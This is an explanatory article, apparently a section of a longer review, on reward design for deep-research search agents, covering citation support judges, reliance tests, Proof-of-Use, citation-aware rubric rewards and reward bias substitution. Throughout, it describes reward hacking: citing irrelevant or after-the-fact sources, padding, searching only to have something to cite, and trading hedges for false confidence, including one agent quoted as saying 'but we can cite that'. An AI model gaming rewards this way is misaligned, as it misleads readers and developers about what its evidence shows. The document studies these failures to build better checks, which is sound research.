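Han and colleagues tested their support check more directly. Two people with relevant expertise independently judged whether the cited sources supported each of 100 claims. They agreed closely (kappa = 0.80) and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged 82 claims supported and 5 unsupported.

The automatic judge, GPT-5-mini, was 77.0% accurate on the original claims. The researchers also altered supported claims, for example by changing a number or reversing the meaning. The judge was 88.5% accurate on this set.

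The published percentages for the original claims fit a test set of 87 claims, of which 82 were supported and 5 were not. If that was the test set, the judge got 20 claims wrong, including at least 15 supported claims that it rejected. A judge that always answered "supported" would have scored higher, at 94%, but would have caught none of the unsupported claims.

Rejecting good claims at random would only add noise to training, but rejecting some kinds of good claims more often than others would be worse. To save money, DEER's judge reads only the two most relevant passages of a source, about 1,000 tokens each, which a search program selects. A copied sentence should be easy to match with its passage, while a conclusion that draws on several parts of a paper may need text that the judge never sees. Training on such a check could therefore push an agent towards copying. Giving the judge four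 passages instead of two raised accuracy only to 79.3% and increased the cost by about a third.

Mistakes also occur before a claim reaches the judge. The program that extracts claims found 91% of the 728 claims that humans had annotated in two reports. It was less accurate at deciding which claims needed outside evidence, with an F1 of 79%.

### What the checks cost

Han and colleagues made verification more efficient by grouping claims that cite the same source and showing the judge only the relevant passages. The last column gives the F1 of the judge's verdicts.

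| Method | Cost per 1,000 claims | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One claim at a time, whole source | $12.84 | 87.3% |
| Groups of 20, whole source | $3.46 | 91.6% |
| Groups of 20, relevant passages only | $0.95 | 87.3% |

Grouping made the check cheaper and more accurate. Using only the relevant passages cancelled the gain in accuracy but cut the cost by another 73%. A complete DEER evaluation, including the rubric grading, costs about $0.50 to $1 per report.

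That is affordable for a benchmark, but training requires far more checks. DR Tulu wrote eight reports on each of 32 questions at every training step, or 256 reports. The finished model averaged about 36 citations per report on ScholarQA. If each citation corresponds to one claim, each step has about 9,200 claims to check. At DEER's lowest price, this would cost roughly $9 per step, $5,700 for the first 650 steps and $35,000 for all 4,000. DR Tulu used a different judge and shorter source texts, so its actual costs would have differed, but the estimate suggests why a developer might switch the check off.

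Using a smaller judge is one way to save money. Shao and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 steps of DR Tulu's training using Qwen3-8B, the small model DR Tulu started from, to judge citations and rubrics and to write new rubric criteria. The agent's ScholarQA score rose from 72.3 to 85.3, compared with 85.8 when GPT models did this work. The citation reward was active only for the first 650 steps, and the comparison doesn't separate citation quality from the rest of the score. It also doesn't show whether the weaker judge would be easier to game over a longer run, as the weak rubric judge was in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

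## Checking that the agent relied on the sources it cites

A support check compares a claim with its source, so it can't show whether the agent used the source to reach the claim. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a search agent was asked for the nationality of a journalist whom a certain spy had helped with a novel. After 37 rounds, the agent had not identified the spy. It had found an American columnist who writes spy novels, but no evidence that the spy had helped him. It answered "American" anyway and cited the columnist's Wikipedia page. The correct answer was Australian, but the statement that the columnist is American would pass a support check because the page describes him that way.

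A reliance check tests whether the answer depended on the source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced the statement. They use the term post-rationalization for when a model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees.

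### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built to answer questions from retrieved text with citations. It wrote single answers from five retrieved documents. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question and cites its documents.
2. The researchers take a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different document.
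3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that phrase.

The phrase adds no facts, so a model that cites documents for their content should ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered document in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but not previously cited, in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and in 12% when it was chosen at random.

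Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the planted words. In the second kind of case, the researchers chose documents the model already cited, so if the test counts a citation anywhere in the answer, the control rate is 100%. That count can't show whether the planted words had an effect. For relevant but uncited documents, the control rate is zero, so the planted words explain the whole effect.

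They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. The table shows how often each model's citation moved to the altered document.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
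| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Rewarding correct answers did not make the citations detectably more faithful. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. All the models received the same five passages and could not search, so the results may not hold for agents that choose their own sources.

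Wallat and colleagues also used Natural Questions but found a rate of 57% for the same kind of document, compared with 14% in the other study. The two studies used different models and phrases, and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the planted phrase reappeared. No single figure describes how often language models post-rationalize.

The test is also indirect. If the citation moves to the altered passage, this shows that the model chooses citations partly by matching words, but the answer itself may still have come from the original document. Even if the citation doesn't move, the model may have answered from memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a moved citation could also mean the model was following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage now contained the words.

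van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that tests of inputs and outputs cannot settle the matter. A model that remembers Uganda's capital will write "Kampala" whether or not it uses the document. They therefore looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran it with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values changed its tendency to cite. Much depended on whether the same name, such as Uganda, appeared in both the document and the question. The values at the point where the model produced its answer were not among the most decisive. This suggests that citing can run alongside answering instead of following from it, at least in one small model answering one-fact questions.

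### Whether readers should care

A correct citation may be enough for a reader who only wants a checkable source. If a report describes the result of a vitamin D trial and the cited paper gives that result, the reader can confirm it even if the agent wrote the claim before finding the paper. People also write from memory and look up the reference afterwards. Penalizing an agent for this could make its reports worse if it responded by dropping well-supported claims that it already knew.

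Khan and Bhuyan argue that post-rationalization defeats even a careful reader, who opens the cited passage, finds the claim's wording and is reassured. But in their experiment the wording was there only because they had planted it. A stronger objection concerns the sources that the reader never sees. Suppose a claim is false, but each page on the subject independently has a 20% chance of backing it. An agent that looks through ten pages for support will find at least one

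1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

of the time. The citation passes a support check, and the reader doesn't learn that most of the other pages disagreed. This matters less for a settled fact than for a disputed one, or for a finding that newer research has overturned.

Search agents often start from their own guesses. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Without any tools, the best model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When the agents searched a fixed collection of documents, more than half of their queries built on information that had first appeared in their own reasoning. When they retrieved supporting evidence, they used it within three rounds less than a third of the time.

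*LiveBrowseComp* then removed every supporting document from the collection. Average success fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without any search. The paper attributes this to agents using search mainly to confirm what they already believe. But an agent that only added citations to a remembered answer would have kept that answer when the search failed. These agents often failed to give answers they could have given from memory, so the confirming page did matter, even if the answer didn't come from it.

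*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) also found that agents needed the evidence. On 366 questions where only some agents retrieved the key documents, the agents that retrieved them were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the rest. This doesn't rule out that the successful agents guessed the answer before finding the documents, because an agent that already suspects the answer knows what to search for.

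### Proof-of-Use

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, built a reliance check into the reward for a search agent that gives short answers. They wanted to prevent what they call tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward for correct answers and well-formed tool calls even though its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. They say an agent may be doing this if it falls back on a narrow set of tools, or if its reasoning and answers stay the same when someone changes the search results.

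DeepResearcher, an existing agent, showed the first sign after it was retrained with more tools. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. This is weak evidence on its own, because an agent can favour one tool and still use what it returns.

In Proof-of-Use, every retrieved item has an ID. After each search, the agent must state whether the results were useful and, if so, cite the IDs of the useful ones. The reward has three parts.

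The citation reward for each step is +1 if the statement is well formed, the verdict and citations are consistent, and the IDs exist, and −1 otherwise. The overall citation reward is the average over the steps. It doesn't test whether the cited text supports the statement.

The **evidence-sensitive reward** compares the probability of a "helpful" verdict before and after a program alters the evidence:

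- If the agent said "yes", the program replaces the cited text with unrelated text. The reward is the drop in probability.
- If the agent said "no", the program replaces one result with an invented passage that is relevant to the query. The reward is the rise in probability.

For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the cited text disappears, the reward is 0.6. To save computing time, the main experiments test one randomly chosen step per attempt.

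The **answer reward** combines a judge's rating of how well the cited evidence supports the answer with a rating of whether the answer is correct:

answer reward = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

α = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(κ × (average correctness − τ)))

The average covers recent training batches, τ sets the level of correctness at which the two ratings count equally, and κ sets how sharply the weight shifts. If τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, for example, the support rating gets 95% of the weight when the average is 0.2 and 5% when it is 0.8. Early in training, when correct answers are rare, the agent can still learn from the support rating.

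The total reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the overall format is invalid.

### How an agent could display reliance

The evidence-sensitive reward measures the agent's verdict on the evidence, not its answer, so an agent could learn to output "yes" for any text on the right topic and then answer from memory. For example, replacing a vitamin D trial with a passage about football would lower the probability of "yes", and the agent would earn the reward without having used the trial's result. A stricter test would replace the result with its opposite and check whether the answer changes.

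Suppose an agent already knows the answer late in training, when support has 5% of the weight. If it answers without searching, it gets no citation or evidence-sensitive reward, and its total is about 0.95 ÷ 3 = 0.32. If it first searches and cites a page on the topic that doesn't support the answer, it could earn (1 + 0.6 + 0.95) ÷ 3 = 0.85. The reward therefore favours searching just to have something to cite over not searching. Ma and colleagues don't report an agent doing this.

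Rewarding a higher probability of "yes" for an invented passage could also teach the agent to treat anything relevant as useful, whether or not it is true.

### What Proof-of-Use improved

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two sets of questions that require combining facts. Across seven test sets, a judge rated 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points more of the model's answers correct than of DeepResearcher's when both used the same tools. Another system scored higher than the model on three sets when measured by F1, which here is word overlap with the reference answer.

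Adding an irrelevant tool also lowered the agent's score less than DeepResearcher's. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

Accuracy doesn't measure whether an agent relied on its sources. *DeepStress* (2026) gave search agents only false information about the facts they needed, and they still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly. It recommends against using HotpotQA to evaluate search agents without also testing the models with search turned off. Training on questions a model can answer from memory has the same weakness, because a remembered answer earns the same correctness reward as one the agent looked up.

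Ma and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the text of search results with the word "content". DeepResearcher continued as if it had found information, while the Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. They describe this contrast as consistent but give only one example and no rate. The test also closely resembles the Proof-of-Use agent's training, and an agent could pass it by noticing that the result was empty.

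The paper's ablations, which change one part of the reward at a time, also measure performance, not whether the agent relied on its sources. Altering the evidence at two steps instead of one made training more stable and improved the final result. Fixing the balance between support and correctness slowed early learning and lowered final performance. Without the support rating, training often collapsed in its later stages.

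### Citation-aware Rubric Rewards

Zhang and colleagues require the agent to show evidence for each step towards its answer. Their method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, uses artificial questions that combine many facts. Consider this invented question: "In which city was the scientist born who led a certain vitamin D trial and later ran a national health agency?" Before training, a language model splits each question into single statements with placeholders for the names the agent has to find:

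- E2 is the vitamin D trial described in the question.
- E1 led E2.
- E1 later ran a national health agency.
- E1 was born in E0, the answer.

After the agent answers, the method scores its response in three stages:

1. A judge checks which of the hidden names the response gives.
2. For each statement whose names are all present, the judge checks whether the text from the cited pages fully supports it. The program reads at most 20 cited links, so the agent can't raise its score by citing everything.
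3. A program starts at the answer and follows shared names from one supported statement to the next. It discards any statement it can't reach.

The rubric reward is the share of all statements that pass. If the agent never names the scientist, every statement here fails, even if the city is correct.

Zhang and colleagues then combine this with the outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise:

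reward = 0.7 × outcome + 0.3 × outcome × (rubric reward ÷ highest rubric reward in the group)

Here is a group of four responses to the example question, with the advantages that GRPO would assign:

| Response | Statements that pass | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, full chain | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | +0.95 |
| Correct, partial chain | 2 of 4 | 0.85 | +0.55 |
| Correct, no evidence | 0 of 4 | 0.70 | +0.16 |
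| Wrong, full chain | 4 of 4 | 0 | −1.66 |

Training still reinforces the correct answer that lacks evidence, because the wrong answer lowers the group's average score. If all four answers were correct, the one without evidence would score below average.

### Results and gaming of the evidence chain

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters and tested them on four benchmarks of difficult searches with short answers. With a context limit of 128,000 tokens, the method raised average accuracy by 8.0 points for the smaller model and 6.0 points for the larger one, compared with training on correct answers alone.

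These are the smaller model's average scores across the four benchmarks when the researchers changed the reward:

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 36.6% |
| Without checking the hidden names | 34.3% |
| Without requiring a connected chain | 31.9% |
| Correct answers only | 28.7% |
| Rubric reward added for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

When the researchers removed the connection requirement, agents learned to game the task by finding names that satisfied individual statements but had nothing to do with the answer.

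The full method can't detect whether the agent found the evidence before or after settling on an answer. An agent could guess the city, search for a scientist born there, and then collect a page for each remaining statement. Zhang and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. One of their examples shows a milder problem. The question described a spy who blew his cover to a group of foreign officers, but the page the agent found described a former acquaintance. The agent noted the mismatch and added, "but we can cite that". Its answer was correct, and one example can't show that the reward caused the agent to accept the mismatch.

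The method produced more evidence. On BrowseComp questions that all the compared agents had solved, the larger model's responses had connected support for 5.2 of 10.1 statements on average, up from 4.0 after training on correct answers alone. Almost half of the statements still lacked connected support.

Human reviewers agreed with 97.7% of the judge's decisions about names and 95.1% of its decisions about support. But they reviewed only ten responses, all from before reinforcement learning, so the review doesn't show how well the judge works on responses from an agent trained to satisfy it.

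### What a long report lacks

Zhang and colleagues also tested their agents on DeepResearch Bench, where the task is to write a report. The larger model scored 42.0 with their method and 39.3 when trained on correct answers alone. They conclude that the method generalizes well to open-ended research, and that short-answer questions are an effective substitute for open-ended ones in training. But the scores they report don't measure whether the reports relied on their sources. They also acknowledge that their way of writing rubrics may not carry over directly to open-ended training, because open-ended questions don't state all their requirements.

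A long report has no single correct answer to check before giving the evidence reward. That check mattered in the ablation, where giving the reward to wrong answers as well did worse than using no evidence reward. A report also has no single conclusion that all its evidence must lead to. For example, a section on the side effects of vitamin D may be useful even if it has no link to the conclusion about fractures.

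A developer could test reliance by removing a source and having the agent write the report again. If the claim that cited the source disappeared, it may have depended on that source. But reports vary from one attempt to the next, so the test needs a control, as the planting test did. If a claim appears in 80% of reports with the source and 60% without it, the source accounts for only 20 percentage points, and a developer couldn't measure that from a single rewrite. If three trials found the same result, removing one might not change the claim, even if the agent had read and used all three.

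Testing every citation would also take a lot of compute. By the earlier estimate, DR Tulu's training produced about 9,200 citations per step, so each step would require generating at least 9,200 extra reports, not just making brief calls to a judge.

Khan and Bhuyan propose a method that needs neither a judge nor a known answer. During training, a program would plant words from the agent's answer in an uncited passage and penalize the agent if its citation moved to that passage. They have not trained an agent this way. In their tests, they always planted the words at the end of a passage, so an agent trained on the same pattern could learn to ignore the last few words and keep answering from memory.

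## Combining the checks into one reward

GRPO needs a single number for each report, so a developer has to combine the rubric score, the citation score and some lightweight format checks. The usual method is a weighted sum, where the weights determine how much of one quality the agent can trade for another.

### The parts of DeepRubric's reward

Zhu and colleagues train DeepRubric with this sum:

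reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

The citation score combines claim support with citation format, as described earlier. The format score is the sum of four yes-or-no checks, worth 0.5 for putting the report inside the right tags, 0.2 for including inline citations, 0.2 for including reasoning and 0.1 for making a valid tool call. The search score is the number of tool calls divided by six, capped at 1.

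| Part | Maximum share of reward | What earns it | When more stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 0.50 | Meeting the criteria | When every criterion has full marks |
| Claim support | 0.12 | Claims that match their sources | When the average claim is perfect |
| Citation format | 0.08 | Valid, well-spread citations | After six different citations, for the count |
| Presence of citations | 0.04 | Any inline citation | After the first |
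| Other format checks | 0.16 | Tags, reasoning and a tool call | Once each is present |
| Search | 0.10 | Tool calls | After six calls |

An agent can satisfy the last three rows superficially. A citation to a page on the wrong subject earns the same 0.04 as a perfect one, and six nearly identical searches could earn the full 0.10. An agent that formats its report correctly, makes six calls and attaches valid but irrelevant citations to every claim could earn up to 0.38 without meeting any criterion.

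The caps limit gaming because a seventh search or a second citation adds nothing to these parts of the reward. But extra text can keep raising the rubric and claim-support scores, which make up 0.62 of the total, and the formula has no penalty for length. The caps therefore discourage excessive searching more than padding.

The combined reward seems to work. Over 140 steps of reinforcement learning, citation precision on ScholarQA rose from 83.9 to 91.5 and citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2. Zhu and colleagues kept the weights fixed when they compared different kinds of rubric, so that comparison doesn't show which parts of the reward were responsible for the gains.

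Terzolo and colleagues give the rubric a weight of 0.7 and citations, format and search 0.1 each. Including a citation is worth 0.3 of the format score, or 0.03 of the total, and the search score reaches its maximum after three calls. A developer can switch off the judge that checks whether sources support the claims. The citation score then measures only whether the agent retrieved the sources it cites, so citing an irrelevant search result scores as high as citing a good source.

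### Strict marks and temporary rewards

How a judge's verdicts become numbers matters as much as the weights. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a report-writing agent whose judge rates each criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied. StepFun first converted these verdicts to 1, 0.5 and 0, the same marks DR Tulu uses. But strong judges agreed less with one another, and with human experts, when the verdict was "partially satisfied".

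StepFun therefore removed the middle mark. A partly met requirement now earns nothing, while a partly present fault gets the full penalty. Suppose a vitamin D rubric gives weight 3 to the main trials and weight 2 to why guidelines disagree. Here are two reports, scored with DR Tulu's formula:

| Report | Trials | Guidelines | With partial credit | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | Partial | Partial | 0.5 | 0 |
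| Focused | Missing | Full | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Under the strict marks, a report that answers one question properly scores higher than one that touches on both. This should discourage the high-level overviews that other rubric-trained models learned to write, but only if the judge recognizes partial coverage. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often gave credit for a compound criterion when an answer met only half of it. Such an answer still gets full marks under the strict mapping if the judge rates it "fully satisfied". Confusing "partially" with "fully" also now changes the score by the criterion's whole weight instead of half.

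Shao and colleagues instead varied DR Tulu's reward over time, switching the citation reward off after 650 steps and back on near the end. Unlike StepFun's mapping, which makes a criterion harder to satisfy, this schedule temporarily removes a requirement that the agent has mostly learned.

### Adding scores or multiplying them

Suppose report A covers the question well but has poor citations, while report B is adequate on both. The sum gives the rubric a weight of 0.7 and citations a weight of 0.3.

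| Report | Rubric | Citations | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Report A wins when the scores are added, but B wins by a wide margin when they are multiplied. With addition, an extra 0.1 on the rubric always makes up for a loss of 0.23 on citations, so the agent can offset bad citations with padding if the padding satisfies another criterion. Multiplying the scores means that poor citations reduce the value of everything else in the report.

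A gate is a stricter form of multiplication that sets a report's whole reward to zero if the report fails a check. Terzolo and colleagues use a milder factor in ScienceWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out science experiments. An agent could earn partial credit by sorting an object into the right box without testing it. If an agent scores at least 0.5 on a task that requires an experiment but never performs an experimental action, they multiply its score by 0.25. They exempt tasks that need no experiment, because the same rule would punish correct behaviour there.

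Gates make the training signal sparser. If only 10% of an agent's early reports pass, the chance that all eight reports in a group fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Every report in such a group gets zero, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. With a pass rate of 50%, all eight reports fail in only 0.4% of groups.

Gates also magnify the checker's mistakes. If a report deserves 0.9 on the rubric but the citation check wrongly gives it zero, it still earns 0.63 under the weighted sum. Under a gate it earns nothing, which places it below every report that passed. In Han and colleagues' test, the judge appears to have rejected about 18% of supported claims. If those errors were independent, a gate that required all ten claims in a report to pass would accept only about 14% (0.82¹⁰) of fully supported reports. A developer would need a much better judge or a more tolerant threshold, such as seven supported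 claims out of ten.

### When every report gets the same score

A part of the reward has saturated when all the reports in a group score alike on it. It then does not affect their ranking, and smaller differences in the other parts determine what training reinforces.

Suppose four reports get full marks for format and search, and a judge with a slight preference for length gives the longer ones higher rubric scores. The table uses DeepRubric's weights to compare an early stage of training, when the longer reports have worse citations, with a late stage, when all four have equally good citations.

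| Report | Tokens | Rubric | Citations, early | Advantage, early | Citations, late | Advantage, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.9 | +1.34 | 0.9 | −1.34 |
| B | 2,500 | 0.71 | 0.7 | +0.45 | 0.9 | −0.45 |
| C | 3,000 | 0.72 | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| D | 3,500 | 0.73 | 0.3 | −1.34 | 0.9 | +1.34 |

The rubric scores are the same at both stages, but the ranking reverses. Differences in citations initially outweigh the judge's preference for length, but once citations stop varying, that preference alone decides the ranking. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes the push towards longer reports as strong as the earlier push towards better citations.

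The easy parts of a reward are likely to saturate first. In Terzolo and colleagues' environment, agents averaged about 3.9 tool calls per attempt, so many attempts probably earned the full search score, which required three calls. A rubric can saturate too. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' chat-model experiment, every answer received full credit in 41.2% of groups.

A saturated part can still be worth keeping, because it penalizes any later report that fails the requirement. But it can't offset a bias in the parts that still vary. A developer who watches only the total reward could miss that a part has saturated, so it helps to track how much each part varies within a group.

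Terzolo and colleagues tried to give GRPO more information than a single total reward. Their agent grades its own attempts on five skills, such as planning searches and supporting claims. The program divides each attempt's reward between the skills according to those grades, then compares attempts skill by skill. On report writing, this changed the best validation reward by only 0.7% ± 1.7% and made each training step take 64% longer. Separating the skills added little because they mostly rose and fell together.

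### Optimizing a prompt against the score

A developer can also optimize an agent against a combined score without changing the model's weights. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, did this with GEPA, a method in which a language model reads records of the agent's attempts, rewrites the agent's prompts and keeps versions that score well. The agent used GPT-5.4 and had two prompts, one for planning and writing and one for research. It answered questions with known answers from a fixed collection of news articles, and its reward was:

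reward = answer gate × (0.25 × working links + 0.30 × relevance + 0.30 × factual support + 0.15 × citation numbering)

The gate is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. GEPA learned from 24 questions and chose between prompts using another 24. The test of the chosen prompts used 500 questions about topics that neither set covered.

| Questions | Original prompts | Optimized prompts | Gain |
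|---|---|---|---|
| 24 used to choose the prompts | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| 500 on new topics | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |

The gain was real but less than half as large as it first appeared. Two further optimization runs also produced gains on new topics, and the average gain across all three runs was 0.107.

Lumer and colleagues think regressional Goodhart is a more likely cause of the gap than memorization. GEPA chose the best of seven versions using 24 questions and noisy judges, so luck had probably raised the winner's score. Nearly half of the text in the winning prompts consisted of training questions with their answers and sources, but the optimized prompts gained only 0.090 on those exact questions, about the same as on new topics.

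On a subset of 200 new questions, the gains were spread across the parts of the reward that still had room to improve:

| Part of the reward | Original prompts | Optimized prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer gate | 0.895 | 0.925 |
| Working links | 0.827 | 0.913 |
| Relevance | 0.804 | 0.898 |
| Factual support | 0.527 | 0.622 |
| Citation numbering | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Citation numbering was already perfect, so its 15% of the weight could not guide the search. Factual support improved but remained the weakest part. Most of the remaining bad citations pointed to a page on the right topic that lacked the exact fact or didn't support the specific claim. Only four had a link that was unavailable or outside the collection.

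The reports stayed at about 3,200 tokens, although this measurement covers only six questions per prompt. The prompts grew from 1,069 words to 3,611. Two later prompts were even longer and scored worse, so GEPA did not select them.

It is harder to tell whether the agent changed how often it cited. The scores for links, relevance and support are averages over the citations in a report, and the formula doesn't penalize uncited claims. An agent could therefore raise its score by removing every citation except the safest one. The new prompts included rules that should help readers, such as checking that a page supports the specific claim, but the averages can't show whether the reports also left more claims uncited.

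The gate caused the largest losses on individual questions. The new prompts told the agent to put its answer first, and it sometimes committed to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged. A report's score could then fall from about 0.9 to 0, even if its citations were good. On the 200 questions, 12 reports newly passed the gate and 6 newly failed it.

Lumer and colleagues also tested GEPA with only the total score instead of feedback on each part. On a set of 120 new questions, the average score fell by 0.021 instead of rising by 0.075. The exact figures are uncertain because they ran each version only twice, but the result makes sense. A low total could come from broken links or unsupported claims, so the model that rewrites the prompts has no basis for choosing which to fix.

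### Which checks to run first

Multiplying the scores can save money as well as change the ranking. A weighted sum needs every score, but a program computing a product can stop as soon as one factor is zero. Under Lumer and colleagues' formula, a wrong answer makes the citation scores irrelevant, so a program could skip the two judge calls that each citation requires.

For most reports, a sensible order is to check the format first, then look up the cited sources, then ask a judge whether the sources support the claims, since a citation to a nonexistent source needs no support check. Rubric grading also belongs among the later checks because, by StepFun's estimate, it can take dozens of judge calls per report. StepFun trained a smaller judge to make grading less expensive. Reliance tests come last because they may require rewriting the whole report, which would be practical only for a sample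 of reports.

Lumer and colleagues use the same principle within their answer gate:

1. A program looks for the correct answer in the report, after standardizing numbers and punctuation. If it finds the answer, the report passes.
2. Otherwise, the program counts how many of the answer's distinctive words appear. All of them is a pass, and fewer than half is a fail.
3. A language model judges only the cases in between.

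This saves judge calls, but the first step could let a bad report through. If a report lists three possible dates and one is correct, the program finds the match and passes the report without sending it to the judge. An agent trained against this gate could learn to list several answers instead of choosing one. The second step can reject a correct answer because it is worded differently. A developer could reduce both risks by also sending the judge a random sample of the program's passes and failures.

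## Whether suppressing one form of gaming produces another

Most of the countermeasures so far act on one feature of a report, such as its length or its dead links. As training continues with the corrected reward, the agent still learns whatever raises that reward. If padding no longer helps, the agent may exploit another weakness in the scoring, for example by sounding more certain than its sources allow. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

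### Why the pressure can move

The features that reward models favour are usually partly informative. Longer answers often contain more information, for example, so rewarding length is partly justified. These features are also correlated. When a language model is uncertain of an answer, it tends to hedge and elaborate, which links length to expressed confidence. If a developer removes the reward for length, the rewards for the other features remain.

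Reward models are trained on human votes comparing answers. If the preferred answers are usually both longer and more heavily formatted, a reward for length and a reward for formatting explain the votes about equally well, and collecting more votes of the same kind won't show which feature people wanted.

Reward models give higher scores to answers that sound confident. Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions on mathematics and general knowledge. All five reward models they tested tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was added to the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A length penalty also discourages hedging, which adds to the pressure to sound confident.

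A single reward model can have many such weaknesses. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, audited a Skywork reward model. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured 10 that a stronger language-model judge disfavoured. Those 10 included a made-up quotation from a named official and invented supporting details, which would do more damage in a research report than padding. According to the audit, a policy doesn't necessarily learn every bias in its reward model.

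Earlier, in image recognition, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that when researchers stopped classifiers from relying on one misleading cue, the classifiers relied more on another.

Features can also rise and fall together. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a policy that learned to exploit either wordiness or flattery became both wordier and more flattering, so suppressing one might also reduce the other. Lamparth and colleagues found the opposite relationship in 14,375 answers from eight chat models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the question, so a preference for short answers could encourage flattery. Developers therefore can't predict from published correlations which feature will change, or in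 which direction.

### The possible outcomes

To classify a countermeasure, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies, one trained with the original reward and one trained with the corrected reward. They use two kinds of measurement:

change in quality = average true quality with the correction − average without it

drift of a feature = average value with the correction − average without it

They calculate the drift for every gameable feature that the correction doesn't target.

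| True quality | No other gameable feature moves | At least one other gameable feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A length penalty might remove repetition from an agent's reports on vitamin D but also lead the agent to drop some warnings about weak evidence. If readers find the shorter reports better, the developer may start the next round of training without noticing the new fault.

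The table counts changes in either direction. If a length penalty also reduced copied text, the result would fall in the right-hand column, although most developers would welcome it. A developer therefore needs to record whether each feature rose or fell, as well as the label.

Whether correcting for length produces another form of gaming can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. Human voters and model judges may associate length with other features differently, so a correction fitted to human votes might work where one fitted to a model's choices shifts the gaming to another feature.

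### The confidence experiment

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the flat length penalty described earlier. The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models that preferred wrong answers without a hedge. Each policy responded to general requests with single answers of at most 256 tokens. The researchers trained four policies for 600 steps at each of three penalty strengths, λ = 0, 4 and 8.

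They then tested the policies' knowledge on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which asks for free-form answers. On TriviaQA, the policies also had to give the probability that each answer was right. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
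| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last row gives the chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 would mean that confidence carried no information.

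The runs without a penalty stayed close to the starting model on every measure of accuracy and confidence, which shows that the length penalty caused the changes, not reinforcement learning alone. A developer who had checked only length and MMLU would have seen that answers got shorter but missed the harm.

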